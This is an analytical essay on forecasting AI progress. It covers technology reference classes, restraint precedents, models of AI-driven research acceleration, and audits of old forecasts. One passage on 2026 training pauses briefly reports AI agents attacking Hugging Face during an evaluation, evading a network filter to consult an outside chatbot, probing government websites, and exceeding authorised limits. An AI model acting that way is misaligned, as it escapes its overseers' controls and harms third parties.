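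That was a fair description at the time, but the technologies in the group soon progressed at different rates. ChatGPT made text generation mainstream within three years. By 2026 robotaxis carried paying passengers in a limited number of cities and prediction markets had grown quickly in the United States, while solar sails and space tourism remained rare. A forecaster could not have predicted from text generation's place in the middle group that it would be the first to leave.

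His least mature group did worse. It contained teleportation, space colonies and automated data analysis, where he noted that IBM's Watson was still clunky. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool that writes and runs code to analyse a user's files. Automated data analysis had moved from the science-fiction group into everyday office use before most of the middle group had.

Text generation's own record was a better guide. A forecaster who extended the scaling trend that Kaplan and colleagues published in early 2020 would have expected much better text within a few years. The forecaster could not have worked out from the trend when the text would become good enough for ordinary users, but the comparison with speech recognition would have helped by showing that use might rise abruptly. But the abrupt rise was partly due to easier access. OpenAI had already been selling similar models to developers,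 and ChatGPT put one on a free web page that anyone could use.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, describes four regularities in how major advances arrive across technologies. Korzekwa noticed them while studying candidates for sudden jumps and did not test them statistically. He put the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. If the four are independent and equally reliable, that estimate implies about an 84% chance that each is roughly right.

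The first pattern is that new technologies almost always start out terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first aeroplane to fly across the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors sacrificing everything else in the race for a milestone. Theodore Maiman beat his competitors to the first laser with a design that was easier to get working but less practical than theirs.

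Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little fissile material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test. A critic objected that physics left them no choice, since a small trial version would not explode. Korzekwa replied that an easier trial device would have been larger and heavier, and perhaps too big for an aircraft.

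Language models fit the first pattern only in part. GPT-2 could hardly do anything useful, but the original transformer set records in translation in 2017, and OpenAI's first reasoning model was immediately better at mathematics than its earlier ones. The transformer and the reasoning model each changed one part of a system that already worked, whereas Maiman had to get a laser working for the first time. The pattern may therefore apply more to new kinds of AI system than to new methods within existing ones.

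Whether a technology fits the pattern also depends on which version counts as the first. The steam engine breaks the pattern if the first version was Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which was good enough to pump water out of coal mines, but fits it if the earlier steam devices built by Denis Papin and Thomas Savery count as the first.

Korzekwa's second pattern is that progress speeds up after a major advance. The table adds METR's time horizon to three of his examples.

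| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | About 300 years, under sail | About 50 years with steam, then under 20 with aircraft |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth × distance) | 6 years | 2 years, with fibre optics |
| Brightest artificial light | About 10 years | 6 months, with the laser |
| AI time horizon | About 7 months over 2019–2025 | About 4 months since 2024 |

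AI appears to fit the pattern, but the timing makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the change. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The other rows are also somewhat uncertain. Korzekwa notes that a single accelerating curve can fit the whole 150-year record of telecommunications, so the apparent change of speed may be part of a longer trend. His main counterexample is computer hardware, which progressed remarkably smoothly through several changes of underlying technology.

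Even where the pattern holds, forecasters cannot use it to predict how much faster progress will become. Progress speeds up about 20-fold in the light row and less than twofold in the AI row.

The third pattern is that lesser-known advances come shortly before the famous one. Electrical discharge lamps and explosive flashes made artificial light far more intense in the decades before the laser. A drug for bacterial infections was called a "magic bullet" before doctors had penicillin. Language models fit this pattern well. Researchers had used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in older translation systems since 2014. In early 2022, more than two years before OpenAI trained a model to write out intermediate steps, researchers found that models answered better when prompted to do so.

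Almost any invention fits this pattern, because almost every invention has predecessors if one looks far enough back. Korzekwa admits that there is no clear cutoff for what qualifies. He also offers a more mundane explanation, that technology in general was accelerating between 1700 and 1950, so any famous advance from that time was likely to follow a period of fast progress. Forecasters would also need to know how often promising minor advances led to nothing, and that number is missing. Without it, no one could have used the arrival of attention in 2014 to predict the transformer.

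In the fourth pattern, experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and the cable failed as a result. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections. The teams racing to fly the Atlantic, by contrast, seem to have had nothing major to disagree about.

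Language research in 2022 closely fits this pattern. A few months before ChatGPT's release that year, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field and reported the results in "What Do NLP Researchers Believe?". Respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any meaningful sense. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically every important problem in the field.

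However, experts also disagree about many ideas that never work, so disagreement isn't a sign that an advance is near. The pattern is useful mainly as a warning to governments and companies that plan to wait for a consensus before preparing for some AI capability, because if AI follows the pattern, the consensus will come after the capability does.

Another objection is that AI may resemble large ships and tall buildings more than lasers, because developers mostly build bigger versions of what they already have. Korzekwa thought this possible but unlikely. In his reading, building heights hardly followed the underlying technology, since records fell whenever somebody had the money and desire to build higher. Powerful AI is far more valuable than a tall building, so he did not expect developers to leave such large gains unused. If he met contrary evidence, he expected to narrow the class of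 advances to which the patterns apply. That is reasonable, but it makes the patterns harder to refute, and forecasters need to know in advance whether AI belongs to the narrower class.

### Genres of human and machine relations

Stephen Harwood and Sally Eaves use the word "genre" in another sense. Their "six genres of technology" (2020) classify the relations between people and artefacts. The genres range from people interacting with each other to artefacts interacting with each other, and machines become more autonomous along the series. Harwood and Eaves think four features that appear in the later genres could together pose a threat: autonomy, intelligence, language and autopoiesis, the ability of a system to produce and maintain itself.

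Today's AI agents have language, a good deal of intelligence and some autonomy, and they can exchange messages with each other. They are much further from autopoiesis, because people still build the chips, supply the electricity and run the data centres. A forecaster can therefore use the scheme to decide what to watch for next, but not to predict when it will happen, because the scheme attaches no durations to the genres and doesn't require the later ones to arrive at all. To get a date, the forecaster would have to measure one of the features over time and extend the trend, and the forecast would then be based on that trend rather than on the scheme.

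### Technologies that people hold back

Flying cars belong to a larger class of technologies that engineers can build but that cost, law or choice keeps out of use. Cost can fall without anyone deciding that it should. A law remains in force until legislators change it, but it may not apply in other countries. A voluntary halt lasts only while everyone who could break it has a reason not to.

Supersonic passenger flight shows how long restraint can last. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise. Concorde, which had high fuel bills and few permitted routes, made its last flight in 2003. Since then, the fastest airline journey has been slower than it was in 1976. A forecast that extended the 1960s trend in airliner speeds would have been badly wrong, although the engineering was sound.

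Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. South Africa built them and gave them up. Japan, Germany and South Korea have the industry to make them and have chosen not to, partly because they rely on American protection. Their restraint did not stop other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons.

In the mildest example, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, after which most of the work resumed under safety rules.

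AI developers began pausing some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI had found in July that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its "Path to Astra" (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

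In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then promised to pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

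Pauses as short as those of August would hardly show in a capability trend. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves the horizon about 8% below trend, well within METR's error bars. The stop would have to last four months to leave the horizon at half its trend value. One company's pause has an even smaller effect, because the trend follows whichever company is ahead. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

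Asilomar looks like the closest precedent. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, much as the biologists resumed once they had rules. Supersonic flight is a poor match because it lost money and faced a legal ban. AI companies have growing revenue, and at the end of September the American president promised never to "stifle" AI. That comparison would change if a government imposed a ban or developers agreed on limits they could verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for coordination on the pace of development in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. But in February of that year, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

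### Rival readings of the same history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, see the choice of precedent as the real subject of the dispute about AGI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists treat this as inevitable and weak ones as likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but use different curves from the transformationalists, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

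According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. The third depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks. Everyone who forecasts AGI assumes an answer to each question, and Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove any of these answers.

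Their best example is the long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis's research supplied much of the data Kurzweil used to argue for exponential progress towards a singularity, but Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about when the curves will level off, and data from before the midpoint usually can't settle that.

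Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and states that expect a rival to build it will hurry to build it first. Anthropic's condition about its lead fits this reasoning. The reasoning also creates a problem for analogies with technologies such as the contact lens, whose development was not sped up by governments' fear of foreign rivals. The atomic bomb is a better comparison in this respect, because American scientists feared that Germany would build one first.

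The claim that these disagreements lie beyond evidence goes too far, as two of Fisher and Severini's own cases help to show. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it did not. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis had called his figure notional, but it still implied that more than three times as many Americans would be offline as actually are.

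Both men drew a checkable claim from history. Whether a machine can be truly intelligent may have no empirical answer, but forecasters can score predictions of next year's time horizons or the number of firms that use AI. Adams's forecast took more than a century to fail, which is far too long for a useful test. If a reading of history also yields predictions about the next two years, their failure can discredit it while that still matters.

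### Choosing among analogies

*Against ‘instantaneous’ expertise* raises a stricter objection. An experienced designer can use past cases to form a hypothesis about how a new technology might work, but her memory of them is not evidence that it will. Extraordinary claims about future technology often have no relevant past cases. The objection is right about single analogies, such as the resemblance between AI and the iPhone, which does not show that anyone is secretly building AGI. But it is too strict for classes with a known record, because a base rate is evidence, though often weak.

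A critic of Korzekwa's patterns argued that history offers no lessons at all, because people can find examples to support either side. They can cite the Wright brothers against sceptical experts or the flying car against enthusiasts. He would look at physics instead. In the early twentieth century, precise measurements of atomic masses, unlike the history of explosives, would have shown how much energy a nuclear weapon could release.

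Physics did give the better estimate of the bomb's power, but it could not be used to predict whether a government would pay for one or when it would be ready. AI also has no equivalent of the measurements behind that estimate. The physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information shows that computers could become far more efficient, but no known law converts computation into the ability to run a company or prove a theorem, so forecasters depend on measured trends to estimate that relationship.

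When trends can't answer a question, such as how long a voluntary pause will last, forecasters can use several analogies to limit the damage from a badly chosen one. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that the leading developers will be restricting their training two years from now. Her illustrative estimates might be 80% based on supersonic flight, 30% based on nuclear weapons and 10% based on the DNA experiments, for an average of 40%.

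| Forecast | Brier score if they are | Brier score if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| One analogy chosen at random (average score) | 0.447 | 0.247 |
| Average of all three | 0.360 | 0.160 |

The average does better by 0.087 whatever the outcome, because the gain equals the variance of the three probabilities. A forecaster who could reliably pick the right analogy would do better still, but judging by the argument between Kurzweil and Modis, even specialists with the same data cannot count on picking it.

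The average depends on which cases are on the list, and the forecaster could still pick ones that favour the answer she wants. A safer procedure is to choose the relevant features first and then look for technologies that share them. To forecast the length of a pause, she might choose the number of competitors, how easily they can check on each other and how much money they lose by waiting. Human cloning and geoengineering would then be candidates as well, and she should add them before looking up how long people held them back.

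## Technologies that speed up their own development

AI can do some of the research that improves it, which supersonic aircraft and recombinant DNA could not. If this feedback is strong, AI could improve faster and faster, whereas its supposed precedents improved at a steady rate. Some people therefore argue that AI has no reference class.

### Tools that make better tools

Weaker feedback of this kind is common. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut unusually accurate screws. A lathe's accuracy depends partly on the screw that guides its cutting tool, so better screws made it possible to build better lathes, which cut better screws. But the lathes only made parts. People still had to think of each new design, and better lathes did not increase the number of engineers who could do that.

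Computers are a closer precedent because they help with design as well as manufacture. Engineers drew the chips of the early 1970s largely by hand, but laying out the billions of transistors on a modern chip requires software running on earlier chips. Yet chips improved at a roughly steady pace for decades. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip now required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Design software helped those researchers, but not enough to offset how much harder their work had become. A forecaster who extended the density trend didn't need to model this feedback separately, because the trend already included its effect.

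Writing, printing and digital networks also helped by letting more people build on each other's results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can accelerate when such gains outweigh the increasing effort needed for further improvements.

Some inventors have tried to create this feedback deliberately. In their debate about AI, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. Many of his ideas eventually spread through the computer industry, but his laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

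AI could differ from all these cases by replacing the researchers themselves. Training a human researcher takes decades, whereas a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips.

### A simple model

Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances.

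If *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a thousandfold rise in *A* cuts the growth rate to 3% of what it was. Keeping the rate constant would take 316 times as many researchers. Chips have followed this pattern, with more and more researchers sustaining a steady growth rate.

If AI supplies the effort, *R* can rise with *A*. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. In the table, *β* is 0.5 and *A* starts out tripling every year.

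| *λ* | Growth rate after a thousandfold rise in *A* | Time the thousandfold rise takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Twice the original | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | Unchanged | 6.3 years |
| 0.4 | Half the original | 9.1 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years, so something outside the model must limit growth before then. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. In this model, it would do so only if *λ* exceeded *β*. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, likewise identifies the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

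Human population is probably the best historical example of strong feedback. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas. In "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993), the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of history, population grew faster the larger it became. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extrapolated this pattern to calculate that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, growth slowed from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1%, because families had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the number of people.

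### Shortages of computing power, experiments and judgement

Research effort will rise more slowly than *A* if researchers also need something else that is scarce. If *R* rises only as *A*^0.7, a *λ* of 0.6 no longer produces acceleration. The growth rate then changes as *A* raised to the power 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.08, so a thousandfold rise in *A* cuts it by about 42%.

Experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for experiments on a fixed supply of chips. If AI makes the first part 12 times faster, the project takes 4.5 weeks, so research speeds up only 2.2-fold. Even if thinking and programming took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5-fold. This may help explain why METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, although the company's staff reported in October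 2026 that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence. Staff had given them quickly in informal polls, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

Researchers may be able to run fewer experiments if they think harder about the ones they do run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They found that the two were good substitutes in one version of their analysis but not in another, which accounted for the growing size of leading models.

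The benefits of better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. In the extreme case, capability would stop rising soon after companies stopped increasing their computing power, however good the new algorithms were.

AI may also produce a growth spurt by improving only one part of the process. If two necessary calculations each use half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. Likewise, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

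People's attention is another limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Companies could reduce this delay by letting agents make more decisions themselves, if the agents' judgement were good enough.

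A company can relieve some shortages of chips and data by selling a better model and spending the revenue on more of both. This feedback is slower than the feedback from better software, because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic began publishing a measure of AI's share of its research in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

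Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating levels. Using the same family of models to do the work and rate it could bias the result, and outsiders would need the task records to check whether it did.

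The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the tasks that Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish only about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The actual gain could be higher because Claude also helps with other tasks, or lower because supervision takes time.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is well past that threshold if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but only about halfway there if AL4 is the minimum.

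### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a test for accelerating AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

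In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi lists later estimates: at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 documentation, and 1.9 times from METR in November. The last increase came largely from adding unreleased models to the data, so these figures don't show that the pace rose from month to month. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the test, and Cotra thinks it already has.

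That reading is reasonable, because the test also counts a doubling that the company expects. But METR's central estimate is slightly below two, and it is less certain than its 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

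The lower figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Todd raised this possibility about an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He also suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run, which would bring future progress forward without lastingly changing its pace. METR later found that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the training run explanation, at least for the whole period since October 2025.

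Reasoning models are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But METR compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models were already spreading, so their arrival alone can't easily explain the later change.

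METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Applying Anthropic's test strictly would require deciding whether AI must account for the whole doubling.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions. He argued that revealing what drives the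 speed-up could help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

Naam's figures from OpenAI's internal research tasks point to much slower progress, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is based mainly on tasks with clear answers, so both could be right. A model can get much better at problems whose answers can be checked automatically while improving slowly at choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment makes no sense. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an acceleration in narrow capabilities without one in broad capabilities. If AI's help in research depends mostly on narrow capabilities, Naam's data do not rule out strong feedback, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI is improving equally fast at everything else.

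### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, and others mean fully autonomous development. Cunningham and colleagues instead define a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps progressing faster even if companies add no more researchers or chips. In the simple model, this happens if

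(*λ*/*β*) × *s* > 1

where *s* is the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. For them, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability.

They estimate *λ*/*β* at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points when *A* increases by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each further ECI point increased research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

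The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for software engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the fourfold gain.

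This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. The paper also mentions an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, and if research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reported that two of the paper's authors can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

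Feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress, so METR's doubled pace does not show that the threshold has been crossed. At 9% per point, the left side of the condition is about 0.56. If people and chips keep increasing at their old rates, growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times its rate without feedback. The pace would double and then stay roughly constant, and a forecaster who saw only the doubling could not distinguish this from the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

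### Which lessons from past technologies survive

If the feedback is strong, forecasts that use calendar time are the most vulnerable. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges would be too narrow, because they assume that a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same. Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years from a research idea to a solid demonstration is based on projects in which people did the research. AI Impacts' yearly chance of a jump has the same weakness, because AI systems might do decades' worth of human research in one year.

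These forecasts could also fail before AI does all the research. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that progress accelerates substantially before research is fully automated.

Relationships between progress and its inputs should be more reliable, and Shah and colleagues framed their continuity assumption to allow for a runaway feedback loop. A forecaster who shares that assumption can plot capability against computation and research effort, and forecast those inputs separately. Converting AI's work into research effort is the hard part, because nobody knows how many human researchers it would take to match a thousand AI agents.

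Past technologies can help with other parts of the model. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Forecasters have good reason to expect the same in AI, even if AI does the research. The claim that AI has no reference class therefore goes too far, although there is no good precedent for how quickly research effort rises with capability.

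History also remains useful for forecasting the supply of chips and electricity, and political resistance to new construction. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Faster research on algorithms would not by itself overcome that opposition. It might reduce the need for new data centres, but only if the new algorithms worked well without larger training runs.

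Forecasts of AI adoption depend on whether the acceleration in AI progress extends beyond narrow capabilities. If AI mainly gets better at programming and mathematics, the time hospitals and factories usually take to adopt new technology should remain a fair guide to how quickly they will adopt AI.

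## The record of technology forecasts and AI forecasts

Analysts have checked whether hundreds of old technology forecasts came true. Some analysts also recorded the kind of technology each forecast was about, so their data can be used to test whether some kinds are easier to predict than others.

### How the audits scored old forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. The study came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts first verified 310 forecasts. For an extension in 2012, they searched 300 documents and extracted 2,279 forecasts, of which 2,092 were precise enough to assess. They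 determined the outcomes of 1,055.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's time span, before or after the predicted date. Long forecasts did badly even though this rule gave a twenty-year forecast a twelve-year window.

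Fye and colleagues found that only a forecast's method and time span had a statistically significant effect on its accuracy. Forecasts from numerical data were more accurate than forecasts from judgement. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but numerical methods were better at predicting when they would happen. The attributes without a significant effect included the technology's field, maturity and complexity, which roughly correspond to the classes in a taxonomy. Forecasts about computers and robots were still more accurate than the rest, and the researchers could not explain this from their data.

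The audit measured how often published forecasts came true, not how fast the technologies improved. A taxonomy could therefore be useful even if none of these attributes was related to forecast success. For example, knowing a technology's class might correctly raise a forecast of its annual improvement from 5% to 30%, even if forecasters who ignored the class were right equally often in every class.

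### Forecasts of ten years or more

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a similar audit of long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents dating from 1964 to 2000 and established the outcome of 435. Fewer than a third were about technology, and the rest covered subjects such as population, the economy and energy. About 35% succeeded under the 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

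| Method | Successes | Success rate | Average timing error, for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

This ranking depends on very few documents. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND report, and some of its predictions were so vague that they seemed to have come true already. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. A single NASA report supplied half of the successes for numerical trends, the top-ranked method. Without that report, the method's success rate falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models. NASA may have had an advantage in forecasting equipment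 that it intended to build.

Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. But expert opinion scored only 17% after she removed outliers. Her test could show only that a method was significantly worse than guessing, and she counted a method as better whenever the test didn't show this. The evidence doesn't establish whether expert opinion is better or worse than guessing.

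She also looked for combinations of attributes that would predict a forecast's accuracy, but found none that met her standard of explaining about four-fifths of the variation in errors. Chance plays such a large part in forecasting that hardly anything could meet it. She would have rejected attributes that explained a fifth of the variation, even though they would have been useful.

### Whether the type of technology mattered

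The best comparisons between fields use forecasts made by the same people at the same time. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 as very likely in the last third of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. All the forecasts came from the same book, so differences in method or time span do not easily explain the gap.

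Kott and Perconti's own audit also used forecasts with similar time spans. They took 81 forecasts of military technology, nearly all for 2020, from five publications of the 1990s and around 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts. A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology had reached readiness level 8, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use somewhere in the world. Accuracy differed greatly between technologies that gather or process information and those that mainly have physical effects, such as weapons.

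The overall accuracy of the military forecasts was "quite high", far above the 14% for Fye's long forecasts. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. A military forecast could count as correct if the technology arrived at any time before the deadline, even if it was not widely used, and forecasts could earn partial credit. But Kott and Perconti also made some forecasts bolder by changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", which would have lowered the scores.

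In some collections of forecasts, accuracy therefore seems to depend on the type of technology, even with method and time span held roughly constant. A likely reason is that computing improved along steady trends for decades. A forecaster could use the type of technology to decide how wide an error range to give, but not to set the central estimate.

AI also shows how unreliable a class as broad as computing can be for forecasting. Forecasts about chips have a good record, but in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

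Muehlhauser (2019), who had commissioned Mullins's study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that audits of this kind teach very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities. They also were not randomly assigned to methods, so a method's success may reflect easier questions or better forecasters.

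Most importantly for taxonomies, the audits have no good baseline, so a forecaster can score well by predicting only what is obvious. Muehlhauser did not find the comparisons with random guesses convincing. He suggests comparing each forecast with a simple extension of the earlier trend, or with a poll of educated people from the same time. Without the trend forecasts, nobody can tell from these audits whether a classification would have improved on simply extending the trend.

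### Expert and crowd forecasts of AI

Researchers had doubted expert forecasts of AI for years. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) cites a 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala, which found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were no better than those of non-experts. Brundage cites later work in which predictions from explicit models generally did better than intuitive ones.

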